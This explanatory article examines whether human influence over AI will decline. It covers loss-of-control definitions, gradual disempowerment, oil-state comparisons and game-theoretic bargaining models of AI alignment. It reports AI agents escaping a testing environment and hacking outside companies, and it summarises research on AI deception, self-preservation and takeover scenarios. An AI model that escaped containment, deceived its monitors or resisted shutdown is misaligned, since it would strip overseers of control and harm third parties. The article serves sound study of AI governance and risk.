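# Human influence over the course of AI: whether it will decline, whether AI can be stopped, and how to keep choices open

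## What human influence over AI means and why it could run out

Human influence over artificial intelligence (AI) is the ability of people, alone or through institutions, to change how AI develops and how the world uses it. An engineer who retrains a model has some influence, and so does a parliament that passes a law or a chip maker that chooses its customers. Some researchers argue that this ability will shrink as AI systems take over work that only people could do before, including building better AI, and that societies have to act while they still have it. Some critics doubt that human influence will shrink, some doubt that anyone could slow the technology even now, and some think that rules written too early would do more damage than waiting.

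Leverage is a narrower kind of influence, which comes from being able to withhold something another party needs or to harm that party. A union that can strike has leverage over an employer, while a columnist who changes the employer's mind has only influence. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) models bargaining between people and AI using these two sources of leverage and argues that both fade as AI grows more capable. People have less to withhold once AI can do all human work and robots can run the supply chain for computing. Their threats matter less once the damage they can do is small compared with what the AI can produce. After that, people stay as well off as they were before AI only if the AI is aligned, meaning that it pursues what people want. Mohseni assumes that leverage fades rather than deriving it, so the argument depends largely on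 evidence about how much AI still needs people.

### One system, one company, a whole technology

People can have influence over a single AI system, over the companies that build them, or over the general direction of the technology, and having one kind of influence does not bring the others. An engineer can shut down a model but have no say in whether the company trains a bigger one. The company's chief executive can make that decision but may still be unable to slow the field, because competitors will carry on. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help create the means of slowing the whole field if that ever became necessary. Even Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, signed it, as the blogger thezvi notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

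*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausible goals that would not come about anyway, and then to achieve them reliably. A claim about control therefore has to specify who has it and at what level. The paper gives the example of a farmer with a great harvest who cannot cook and stays hungry. Command over something is of little use if it doesn't get you what you wanted from it. People can also lose control without any AI system gaining power over them, as when courts are overwhelmed by AI-generated fake evidence and lose some of their ability to do their job.

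People exert influence on AI today through half a dozen channels:

- AI companies still need human labour, from researchers to the people who build chips and power stations. Mohseni quotes the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who wrote that people who stay indispensable "retain bargaining power in labor markets and in political decision-making".
- Customers choose what to buy. Mohseni counts a departing customer as a sanction on a misaligned AI system, alongside the monitor who catches it and the developer who retires it.
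- Voters choose lawmakers, and lawmakers can press companies in public. In a September 2026 letter on the New York State Assembly (2026) website, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on the leading developers to coordinate and pace their work. Even politicians with statutes to their name ended up asking.
- Laws put duties on companies. California's Senate Bill 53, as Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of the safety organisation Apollo Research describe it, obliges developers to identify, respond to and report critical safety incidents, including loss of control.
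- Whoever controls chips, data centres or electricity can withhold what AI needs to run. That leverage belongs to the holder of the chokepoint, Mohseni points out, and everyone else benefits only if the holder treats them well.
- People and firms can refuse to cooperate. Anthropic would not allow domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons with its technology, and the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, nearly a thousand staff at those two companies then urged their employers to resist similar pressure.

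Much of this influence is weaker than it looks. AI companies badly need workers, customers and chips, but a single worker, customer or chip supplier who can be replaced has little influence over them.

### Where AI stands, and what "loss of control" covers

In December 2026 the leading AI systems work as agents: they make plans, carry out tasks of many steps and act on the internet with little human oversight. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes how quickly AI advanced during the year. In April Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in common software for almost two decades. In June it disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code. In July OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, revealed that its own agents had escaped a locked testing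 environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two outside companies. Developers also use AI for major parts of their safety and oversight work, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026). According to the July statement, the leading companies believed they could be close to automated AI research, in which AI systems build their successors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which 29 governments back, judged in February that AI agents could not yet operate on their own for long, but that judgment is now out of date.

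Whether the July escape was a loss of control depends on the definition. The *International AI Safety Report* uses the term only for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control when regaining it is extremely costly or impossible, which seems to exclude the escape. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, quoted by Stix and colleagues, covers any system that deviates from its operators' rules or subverts oversight, which would include it. Stix and colleagues looked for an agreed definition, found none, and proposed three degrees based on how much harm an event does and how hard it is to interrupt. A "deviation" causes some harm and is fairly easy to contain, which probably describes the July escape. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage, but people can contain it, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, such as human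 extinction.

A second distinction, between active and passive loss of control, matters more for human influence. In active loss of control, AI systems work against oversight by deceiving their monitors or resisting shutdown. In passive loss of control, people hand over so many decisions, under competitive pressure or out of trust, that they can no longer follow or reverse them. Researchers have tested the active kind far more. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 experimental studies of properties such as strategic deception and self-preservation. They rated the case for loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence rather than the probability of loss of control. The studies mostly used artificial settings and covered systems up to mid-2025, well before the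 agents of July 2026.

Uuk and colleagues left passive loss of control out of their scope, and Stix and colleagues excluded human disempowerment as too uncertain for their method. Yet the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* rates a gradual onset of loss of control as more likely than a sudden one, and the gradual version is closest to a decline in influence. Its fullest form is called gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence as AI replaces people in many small steps, without a sudden takeover.

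### The point of no return

If human influence over AI can decline slowly, it may run out before machines visibly take charge. People who work on AI risk often ask how many years remain before an AI takeover, so they can choose projects that will help in time. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that they should plan around the point of no return, after which they can no longer do much to reduce the risk. He says this point may come years before any AI holds political power.

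He gave three examples. In the first, a company has a superhuman AI agent locked in a box and nobody knows how to align it. Rivals are about to build their own, and there is too little time to persuade them of the danger. AI conquest might take years, but the outcome is already settled. The other two examples don't require superhuman AI. In the second, AI systems are weak and narrow, but they have spread through the economy, their capabilities improve faster than safety methods do, and they earn so much money that political opposition defeats every attempt to slow down. In the third, AI is good at persuasion and not much else, and it has damaged public reasoning so badly that no government will take the problem seriously.

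These arguments show that the two dates could differ, but not how likely that is or how wide the gap would be. Kokotajlo also uses "we" to mean only the people trying to reduce AI risk, a small movement that could lose its influence while voters and governments keep theirs. The example of the profitable narrow AI assumes that political positions harden in one direction. That did not clearly happen in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the employees' statement a week after OpenAI disclosed the escape. According to thezvi, Kokotajlo responded by raising his odds that people would choose wisely. Nobody has a test for whether the point of no return has passed. Kokotajlo allows that influence may decline gradually over several years, and that the decline may already have begun.

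### The Collingridge dilemma

An older argument explains why people tend to act late. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, observed that people can avoid a technology's harms only if they know about them and can still change the technology, and that both are rarely true at once. Early on, the technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough to justify changing it. Later, in the words that Croy (1996) quotes in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 designers could have altered it easily, but no one could foresee smog or leaded petrol. Decades later everyone knew about both, but so many other things depended on the car that changing it meant changing them too.

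Collingridge thought better prediction was hopeless, so he advised people to keep their options open and prefer decisions they could correct quickly and cheaply. Croy raises the good objection that flexibility costs money, and nobody can estimate what it is worth in the early days, when Collingridge says prediction fails. Every choice also closes some options and opens others, so the advice only makes sense for someone who can already tell which options are worth having. Croy's own answer is that knowledge comes by degrees. People knew far more about the likely effects of an electric car in 1990 than about those of any car in 1908, and with partial knowledge it is reasonable to make sure that at least some of the paths under development can be corrected.

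The historical record is more encouraging than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, points to cars, aviation and nuclear power, which industrial societies made much safer after the technology had spread. Regulators lagged at first but caught up. They already understood the pollutants from cars. Aviation and nuclear power were harder to analyse, but a limited number of competent organisations ran them and engineers could build in layers of backup. The article puts technologies with "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined" capabilities among the hard cases. General-purpose AI fits that description well, but only a few companies build the most capable systems, which makes it somewhat more like aviation.

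Shen (2026) argues that AI sharpens the dilemma because it changes quickly, works opaquely and spreads across every sector at once. The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* notes that the European Union took more than three years to pass its AI Act, while the technology changed within months. It also warns that the Act may have come too early and could tie institutions to a path that AI does not follow, so the EU may have acted both too slowly and too soon. But Collingridge said only that late control is expensive and slow, whereas a point of no return requires it to be impossible. The law-review article concedes that catching up later counts as success only where the delay is survivable and nothing irreversible happens in the meantime. The central question is whether AI meets those conditions.

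### Halting, pacing and steering

People who want to use their influence while it lasts propose different things under similar names. A halt means that developers stop building more capable AI, either for a fixed time or until certain conditions are met. In 2023, campaigners asked for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. A 2025 statement called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. Superintelligence here means AI that outperforms the best human experts at nearly every intellectual task.

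Pacing means deliberately setting the speed at which more capable AI is developed, without necessarily stopping it. The July statement asked only for the tools to do this, and thezvi attributes much of its support to that limited request, because people could sign without believing it was time to slow down. The signatories disagreed about what should follow. One OpenAI employee wrote that companies must coordinate to slow down in order to survive, while another wrote that they were not in favour of stopping.

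Steering AI means changing which kinds of AI companies build and for what uses, and it may not change how fast the technology develops. A ban on autonomous weapons would be an example. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling warn that talk of responsible innovation can turn into deciding how to carry out the plan that established interests already follow, when the larger choice is which path to take. A halt would not make that choice either, but it would give people time to make it.

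This leaves three questions to test. Will human influence over AI decline? Can anyone stop or slow AI progress, or does competition between companies and countries make that impossible? Which measures would keep human choices open in the meantime?

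## The argument that societies stop serving people once they stop needing them

The fear that people could lose influence to their machines is older than the computer. *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter Samuel Butler wrote to a New Zealand newspaper in 1863, predicted that people would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. Butler expected the machines to be kind because they would need people to build, feed and repair them, and he thought machines that could reproduce unaided were a long way off. He still called for the destruction of every machine. He wrote that if anyone objected that this was impossible, the objection proved that "the mischief is already done" and that human servitude had begun.

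Butler's test is too broad. No modern city could give up its sewers, but the sewers don't rule the city, because people still decide how to build and run them. People lose their influence by depending on something only if they can no longer change it. Butler's remark about kindness is more useful. If machines treat people well because they need people, then people should worry about what happens when that need ends.

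Many people later dismissed Butler because they thought a machine can only do what its makers put into it. The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, answered them with a checkers program that could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. The programmer could still switch the machine off, though, so losing at checkers didn't mean losing control. Wiener made a better point about speed, which is that people who can understand a machine in principle may still understand it too late. He imagined a bottle factory set to maximum output, whose owner could stop the machines at any time but goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

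Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, added competition to the argument. Even if every government were in "deadly fear" of superhuman AI, he wrote, work on it would continue, because the economic and military advantages are so large that a ban only ensures that someone else gets there first. He thought people still had a little influence, because they start the process and can choose its initial conditions. Vinge asserted, but did not show, that no ban could hold. His argument requires that at least one capable competitor could escape every ban, which depends on how easily people can build advanced AI in secret. He also repeated in passing the engineer Eric Drexler's remark that, with powerful enough technology, governments might decide they no longer need citizens.

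### Six claims about gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, built a full argument around that possibility. Their scenario needs no AI system that deceives anyone or seeks power, and no sudden jump in capability. It has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
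2. They serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, buying and striking, and partly because they cannot run without human work and thought.
3. If AI takes over that work and thought, people lose both kinds of hold, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where these systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue the rewards more effectively than people did.
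5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one makes trouble in the others worse.
6. If they all drift together, people will probably end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, perhaps unable even to keep themselves alive. The loss would be permanent.

The dependence on human work and thought described in step 2 produces what the paper calls implicit alignment. A government that needs literate workers and healthy soldiers has a reason to build schools and clinics whether or not anyone votes for them. Kulveit and colleagues say people overlook this because they have never seen a society without it. The lack of such a society to compare against also makes the idea hard to test.

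They offer little support for the opening claim that societies serve people fairly well, and in a footnote they weaken it to "some degree" of alignment. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours defends the claim in its *Gradual disempowerment* by pointing out that humanity has grown more numerous, richer and longer-lived. A critic can reply that many institutions served the public badly before AI arrived. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 US policy questions and found that when most citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, the citizens generally lost. If that is right, people enter the AI transition with weaker means of noticing and correcting problems than the argument assumes. This makes the bad outcome more likely, but it also weakens the explanation that societies serve people because they need them, since the state needed those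 citizens and often ignored them anyway.

Being needed has never guaranteed good treatment. Slaveholders depended on the people they enslaved and still did not serve those people's interests. Dependence protects people when it gives them leverage, and Mohseni's bargaining models describe the loss of that leverage. Some people are also treated well though nobody needs their labour, as when rich countries pay for the care of people too disabled ever to work. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that a working, taxpaying majority votes for that care, and that no society has yet had to extend it to nearly everyone.

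### The economy

In the economy, implicit alignment works as a loop. People earn wages and spend them, and companies compete to supply what they want. Using statistics they consulted in December 2024, Kulveit and colleagues report that US labour receives about 60% of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces, and that this share has changed little for over a century. They put consumer spending at about 70% of GDP. The two figures overlap because one divides GDP by who earns it and the other by who spends it. If AI does the work, most of that 60% stops going to workers, and people can't sustain their current spending unless they find other income.

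The paper gives several reasons why companies would let this happen. A firm that insists on human oversight will lose to rivals whose AI decides faster. A company can copy a trained AI system for the price of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers owe minimum wages and social security contributions for human workers but nothing comparable for software. Students and firms also stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, which leaves fewer capable people to hire and gives employers another reason to automate.

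Wages need not fall at first as AI takes over human work. In a simplified model in the paper, based on simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages grow while AI takes over some tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. Rising wages would therefore not refute the argument, and falling wages might be a late warning.

Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible outcomes, one milder than the other. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off, perhaps better off than now, but their share of economic decisions shrinks towards zero. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and necessities become unaffordable even though the economy looks rich by the usual measures.

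The argument is weaker about who spends than about who works. About 40% of US output already goes to something other than labour, much of it to people who own capital. If AI earned nearly everything and people owned the AI, human wants would still drive demand, though perhaps the wants of very few people. That extreme inequality would be bad, but it would not remove humanity from the economy unless AI systems also controlled the spending. Kulveit and colleagues think they will, because people will delegate more and more purchasing and investment decisions to them, and some systems may in effect own themselves. They also cite the English landed aristocracy, which was rich when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. Because the entrepreneurs were also human, this example shows that owners can lose power during fast growth, but not that ownership can pass out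 of human hands.

### The state

States need people for money, force and administration. Kulveit and colleagues follow the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that rulers' need for taxes and soldiers pushed them towards more responsive government. Even a dictator needs willing police and soldiers. They come from the population they control, so a government that mistreats that population too badly risks a coup or a refusal to fire on a crowd. Tax collection also depends mostly on people complying without being forced.

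AI could weaken all of these at once. Taxes on AI companies could replace taxes on wages. Surveillance and autonomous weapons could replace informers and infantry, and conscripts can refuse orders in a way that well-controlled weapons cannot. Software could do the work of officials who now use their own judgment in applying the law. Governments have many reasons to want these changes: rival states are making them, they save money, and software does not take bribes or build up power of its own. Elections could continue throughout, and politicians would still make the decisions, but AI would advise them on which laws to pass, draft the text and explain existing law.

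Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi dispute part of this picture in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, arguing that even artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human-level abilities across the board) offers no prospect of a truly post-human bureaucracy. They may well be right, but the argument about implicit alignment does not require a state without people. A government that can run its security services with a twentieth of today's staff can keep the most loyal people and pay them well.

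### The comparison with oil states

The closest thing to a test of this argument is countries whose governments get most of their income from oil. Political scientists call them rentier states, because that income is more like rent from land than a tax on people's work. A ruler with oil money can leave citizens untaxed, which gives them less reason to demand a say, and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. Kulveit and colleagues use these states as their main real-world example. "The Intelligence Curse", an essay by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, takes its name from the "resource curse" associated with such countries. They argue that governments and companies that earn their money from AI will have little incentive to invest in people, much like oil-rich rulers today.

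The broad pattern among oil-rich countries supports this argument. According to Brookings' *Book Review* of *The Oil Curse*, the political scientist Michael Ross found that oil-rich countries are 50% more likely to have autocratic rulers. No country with high oil and gas income successfully became a democracy between 1960 and 2010. Several Latin American oil producers did become democratic, but they had earlier experience of democracy and earned less from oil than the leading producers.

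Comparing countries cannot rule out that something else, such as a region's history, explains both the oil and the autocracy. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* partly avoids this problem by following the same countries before and after their oil output peaked. Fifteen years after the peak, the average democracy score was about nine percentage points higher than the trend would predict. This is better evidence that the money itself matters, because the countries' locations and most of their history stayed the same while the money declined. But the effect came mainly from countries whose output peaked after 1980, and many countries without oil became democracies in the same period.

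In *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Smith and Waldner raise the possibility that oil harms democracy only at certain times, such as after the price rises of the 1970s, or only in certain places. The United States and Canada grew rich partly on natural resources and stayed democratic. Oil money arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela.

Norway is the best-known exception. Listhaug (2005), in *Oil Wealth Dissatisfaction and Political Trust in Norway*, describes how the country used its institutions to bring oil wealth under political control, with the state heavily involved in production and a tax system that secured it a large income. But NUPI's *Public brainpower critical for managing natural resources* reports that in the early oil years Norway seemed in some ways to be heading towards corruption, under the influence of powerful figures from the security sector, with striking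 similarities to Russia. Indra Øverland, the researcher NUPI quotes, gives much of the credit for strong resource management to open and decentralised public debate. Stanford's energy programme PESD calls the reality "messy and political" and points to a few key moments when the government curbed the excesses of Statoil, the national oil company.

Norway gives some hope to countries that are already democratic when income from AI arrives, but oil never made Norwegians unnecessary. The state still needed them as nurses, teachers, soldiers and taxpayers, and most never worked in the oil industry. AI could replace several of the things that governments get from citizens at once, while oil replaced only one. Oil also runs out, and countries became more democratic after their oil peaked, whereas income from AI has no obvious peak.

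Another difference between AI and oil may weaken the argument. Oil states often took control of a resource that was already in the ground, while AI income goes first to private companies that a government has to tax. A government may keep good relations with its voters so that it can stand up to those companies. The oil evidence therefore supports a modest claim that, on average, states serve people less when they need them less, most clearly where democracy was already weak. It is weak evidence about what happens in a rich democracy that loses its need for workers, soldiers and officials within a few decades.

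### Culture

The argument about culture borrows from evolutionary theory. Until now, beliefs, stories and customs have needed people to spread them. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear as their communities lost out to others. Kulveit and colleagues think this limited how harmful a culture could become. If AI systems can create, pass on and select ideas, an idea could spread even while the people around it suffer. AI could also test many variations of a message to find the ones people can't resist, faster than societies can learn to recognise the manipulation.

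Their early example is "Sydney", an emotionally volatile character that emerged from Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted its outbursts, newspapers wrote about them, and the posts and articles became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out the same character in Meta's Llama 3.1. Sydney did little harm, but it shows a cultural pattern passing from one AI system to another, though mostly through people, who spread it because they found it entertaining.

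Culture is the hardest of the three systems to assess, because it shapes the preferences it is supposed to serve. If AI-made entertainment changes what people want and then supplies it, observers will disagree about whether anyone has lost anything. Culture's dependence on people was also a very weak limit on the harm it could do. Ideologies that depended entirely on human followers killed tens of millions of people in the twentieth century before they collapsed.

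### How one system weakens another, and who pushes back

A natural objection is that the three systems can keep each other in check, since governments regulate companies and public opinion restrains governments. Kulveit and colleagues answer that harm also spreads through the same connections. The tobacco industry used its money for decades to shape both laws and attitudes. AI companies already lobby, and several of the largest social media platforms belong to companies that invest heavily in advanced AI.

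Remedies can also move the problem from one part of society to another, which the paper calls shifting the burden. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the government taxes AI companies to give everyone an income. People can buy food again, but they now depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depends on their taxes, which gives the government leverage over them. If the government protects people from manipulative AI content, it gains power over what they read and believe. Giving voters more direct power over the government would restrain it, but would also expose it to whatever AI has done to the voters' opinions. The authors' own proposals, such as taxing AI revenue and requiring human oversight, have the same problem, and they expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps.

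This is a good argument against relying on any single remedy, but it doesn't show that remedies fail in combination. A country could pay everyone an income and guarantee it in the constitution, or give citizens AI company shares that no minister can cancel. Such protections depend on courts and officials to enforce them, as do all the protections people have now.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more broadly that gradual scenarios describe only the feedback that makes things worse and leave out the ways people push back, so society slides towards disaster "without meaningful opposition". History suggests that people react to how they interpret a technology, organise around that interpretation and change the technology's course. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the early 1830s. People have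 already opposed AI with hunger strikes, attempts to poison training data, and a writers' strike that demanded rules on its use. Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean a break in society caused by the expectation of superhuman AI. This break could come before such AI exists, and could redirect or prevent it. He also doubts that disempowerment would be uniform worldwide, because the United States, the European Union and China govern AI so differently.

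The criticism about missing feedback is fair, and the pressure for pacing from AI companies' own staff in July 2026 fits it well. But Jedlička's historical cases support it only weakly, because the machine-breakers lost and he concedes that the direct effect of their revolts was often short-lived. A backlash has real force while AI companies still need engineers, customers and electricians, but it might have much less ten years later. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss revolt, and argue that AI surveillance could let governments stop it before it grows. Jedlička accepts that some paths may still end in disempowerment, and does not say when resistance would win. His critique therefore makes it less likely that a decline would be smooth, but does not make the decline itself unlikely.

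### Whether institutions set the pace

If resistance depends on timing, it matters how fast AI replaces people. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that human and organisational change, more than AI capability, will determine how fast society transforms. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But even if an AI can design drugs in an afternoon, clinical trials still take years because of regulation and safety risks. Two of the three had already argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that AI is a transformative technology like electricity and the internet, not a separate species. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended work. When AI agents wrote up open-ended AI research in 2026, expert reviewers rejected the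 papers.

This is the strongest case against the view that people will lose their role within a few years. Each law, licence, professional norm and court that slows AI down also gives someone a chance to say no. Kapoor and colleagues call institutions an important source of stability but think they need serious reform to remain one.

But a slow process can still end badly, and *Gradual Disempowerment* assumes a slow one. Kapoor and colleagues also want to remove some bottlenecks so that people can enjoy the benefits of AI, for example by making drug testing faster and more efficient. Many bottlenecks exist because a person has to check something, and removing them one at a time, each for a good reason, is close to what Kulveit and colleagues are worried about. Whether this reduces human influence depends on the design of the new process. If computer simulation replaces part of a drug trial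 and a regulator still decides on approval, people get a faster trial and give up little influence. If the regulator cannot understand the simulation and approves whatever it recommends, people no longer make the decision. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, people have more time to make such choices well, but competition will still push them toward the faster design.

### Permanence is the weakest claim

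The sixth claim, that the drift ends in permanent disempowerment, is the weakest. The claims about dependence have at least the oil evidence, and the claim that systems corrupt one another has examples such as tobacco, but nothing comparable supports permanence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that handing decisions to AI does not establish that disempowerment is permanent. People may keep the right to take decisions back, the ability to replace one AI system with another, and institutions that can revise the whole arrangement. Anyone who predicts a permanent loss has to explain how each of these fails, and evidence for one step toward that loss is not evidence for the next.

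Kulveit and colleagues answer that property seizures, revoked rights and even genocides ended partly because the regimes behind them still relied on people and broke down when they failed to meet basic human needs. Without that reliance, a bad system might last indefinitely. This makes past recoveries less reassuring than they seem. But regimes have also fallen because they lost wars, their leaders quarrelled, or the people in charge changed their minds, and those causes of recovery would remain.

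80,000 Hours suggests another possible solution, which is that AI systems could help people see the problem and fix it, if those systems are not scheming against anyone. A voter with a capable and honest AI adviser might understand a government budget better than most legislators do today. Whether this works depends on who controls the best systems, since a government or company with far more computing power could out-argue and outmanoeuvre millions of citizens who have only cheap assistants. It also depends on people asking for help before they come to rely on the arrangement they would need to change.

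Estimates of the permanent outcome's likelihood are personal judgments. Kulveit and colleagues give no estimate of their own but quote the researcher Andrew Critch, who puts a 50% chance on humanity gradually ceding control to AI in a way that leads to extinction. He places most of that probability between 2030 and 2040. 80,000 Hours describes itself as very uncertain. A high estimate would need evidence that voters, owners and officials are likely to lose every means of reversing course before enough of them want to use one.

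## Bargaining models of when people lose leverage over AI

Kulveit and colleagues argue that societies look after people partly because they need them, but don't work out how much a society must need people to keep looking after them. Mohseni tries to work this out with bargaining theory, the part of game theory that studies how two parties split the gains from cooperating. What each party gets depends on its fallback, which is what it would have if they failed to agree. For example, a worker with savings and another job offer can hold out for better pay than a worker with neither.

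Without a deal, people facing a very capable AI could end up worse off than they were before AI existed, because the AI might outbid them for land and energy or beat them in a fight. Bargaining guarantees people only what they would get without a deal, so a deal can be peaceful and acceptable to both sides and still leave people worse off than if nobody had built AI. Mohseni takes life before AI as the baseline and asks when people can stay above it.

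### The parts of the model

People and AI divide one unit of resources. People get a share x and the AI gets the rest. The outcome also depends on these quantities:

- Productivity (s) is how much more people can do with resources once AI helps them. Before AI, s is 1.
- Capability (κ) is how much of its own goal the AI achieves with each unit of resources.
- Independence (θ) is the fraction of its productivity that the AI would keep if people supplied nothing. At 0 it can do nothing without them, and at 1 it doesn't need them at all.
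- The costs of conflict are δ, the fraction of their pre-AI wellbeing that people would lose if bargaining failed, and γ, the fraction of the AI's maximum output that people could destroy.
- Bargaining power (p) covers anything else that helps the AI get a better deal, such as patience and speed.
- Alignment (α) is the weight, from 0 to 1, that the AI gives to people's wellbeing rather than its own goal.

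Mohseni uses "goal" to mean only a pattern in how AI systems reliably behave, not anything about their inner states. If AI remains a tool with no goals of its own, the other party in the bargain is whoever controls it, and α measures how much those people care about everyone else.

In the worked examples, people's wellbeing is 1 − e^(−sx), where x is the share of resources they hold and s is how productive those resources are in their hands. Each extra bit of resources helps less than the one before. Before AI, people hold all the resources and s is 1, so their wellbeing is 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.632. If AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands, people need only a fifth of the resources to be as well off as before, because 5 × 0.2 = 1. Mohseni calls this share x_h.

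### Why trade stops protecting people

Start with an AI that gives no weight to people at all (α = 0). On its own it produces κθ. If it leaves people a share x that is large enough to keep their labour and institutions running, it works at full productivity with fewer resources and produces κ(1 − x). The deal is worth it to the AI only if

κ(1 − x) > κθ, which means x < 1 − θ.

People are better off than before AI only if x is greater than x_h. Both conditions can hold only if

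θ < 1 − x_h.

In the example, x_h is 0.2, so trade can protect people only while the AI's independence is below 0.8. At an independence of 0.7, the AI would give up to 0.3 of the resources for human help, and any share between 0.2 and 0.3 leaves both sides better off. At 0.9 it would give at most 0.1, which leaves people with a wellbeing of about 0.39. (The full theorem also requires the share that keeps human labour and institutions running to be below 1 − θ. The example assumes that this share is under 0.2.)

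Capability appears on both sides of the inequality and cancels out. A highly capable AI may have to treat people well if it still needs them to run its power stations, while a much less capable AI that needs nobody lacks that reason to do so. Similarly, the microbe *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria, the parts of a cell that usually supply its energy, after it acquired another way to do a job it had needed them for.

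Staying below the limit makes a good deal for people possible but doesn't guarantee it. If the AI has nearly all the bargaining power, it will give people only what keeps them working or what they would have if talks failed, whichever is more. For example, if failed talks would cut people's wellbeing to half its old level, and 5% of the resources would keep them working, they would end up with about half of what they had before AI. This would be true even if the AI could do nothing without them. Mohseni traces one path through the transition in which people need a third of the resources, and trade stops protecting them when independence is only about 0.34, roughly half the theoretical limit of 0.67. Competition between AI systems for human help would raise people's share, but never above 1 − θ.

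Threats can add to what people get from being needed. People can stay above the baseline without alignment only if

(1 − θ) + γ > x_h.

Suppose people could destroy 5 units of AI output. At a capability of 10, that is half of what the AI could produce, so threatening to destroy it could protect people even from an AI that did not need them. At a capability of 100, it is only 5%, far less than the fifth they need. A relationship that depends on threats alone is also unhappy, because the AI would do better if people weren't there.

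### How much alignment would replace leverage

Once the AI is fully independent and people cannot hurt it, they stay above the baseline only if the AI gives enough weight to their wellbeing. Leaving them the share x_h costs the AI κx_h of its own output and gives people their old wellbeing of 0.632. The AI accepts this only if

α × 0.632 > (1 − α) × κ × 0.2.

Rearranging gives the lower bound on alignment:

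α > 0.2κ / (0.2κ + 0.632).

At a capability of 10 the requirement is 2 / 2.632, or about 0.76. At 100 it is 20 / 20.632, or about 0.97. If the AI also has all the bargaining power, these rise to about 0.84 and 0.98 respectively. The exact figures mean little because they depend on the units used to measure the two payoffs. The important result is that the requirement approaches 1 as capability grows, so even a slightly misaligned AI would leave people worse off than before.

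That result also requires the value of an extra unit of resources to the AI to keep growing relative to its value to people, an assumption Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals. Suppose instead that AI raises human productivity as fast as its own capability grows, so that s rises from 5 to 50 while κ rises from 10 to 100. People then need only 2% of the resources, and the bound stays at 0.76. Mohseni replies that there is a limit to how much technology can reduce the land, food and energy people need, while an open-ended goal can use any amount.

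Mohseni also solved the model for 16,384 combinations of parameter values. Among those where the AI was highly independent and strong in bargaining and people had much to lose from conflict, the median alignment required was 0.98 if the AI's appetite for resources grew with its capability, and 0.51 if it did not. The strongest claim therefore depends heavily on this one premise about AI goals. The figures depend on the ranges Mohseni chose and don't measure how likely either case is.

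Given the model's definition of the payoffs, Mohseni proves the limit on independence and the lower bound on alignment, and neither result depends on a particular theory of how parties split their gains. But nothing in the model makes independence rise. Mohseni assumes that it does, and also that threats fade, that more capable AI will bargain better, and that people will lose more in a conflict. If the economy keeps creating new tasks that only people can do, AI might never stop depending on people.

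### Why people might halt a good deal

People may see this decline coming. An AI that grows stronger every year cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms, because later it will be able to renegotiate them. Political scientists use the same logic to explain why a declining power sometimes starts a war it would rather avoid.

In a two-period version of the model, people can stop AI development after the first period and keep their current deal. They do so whenever the next deal would be worse for them. Some of these halts forgo gains that both sides could have shared. Mohseni proves that a binding promise from the AI would prevent every such halt.

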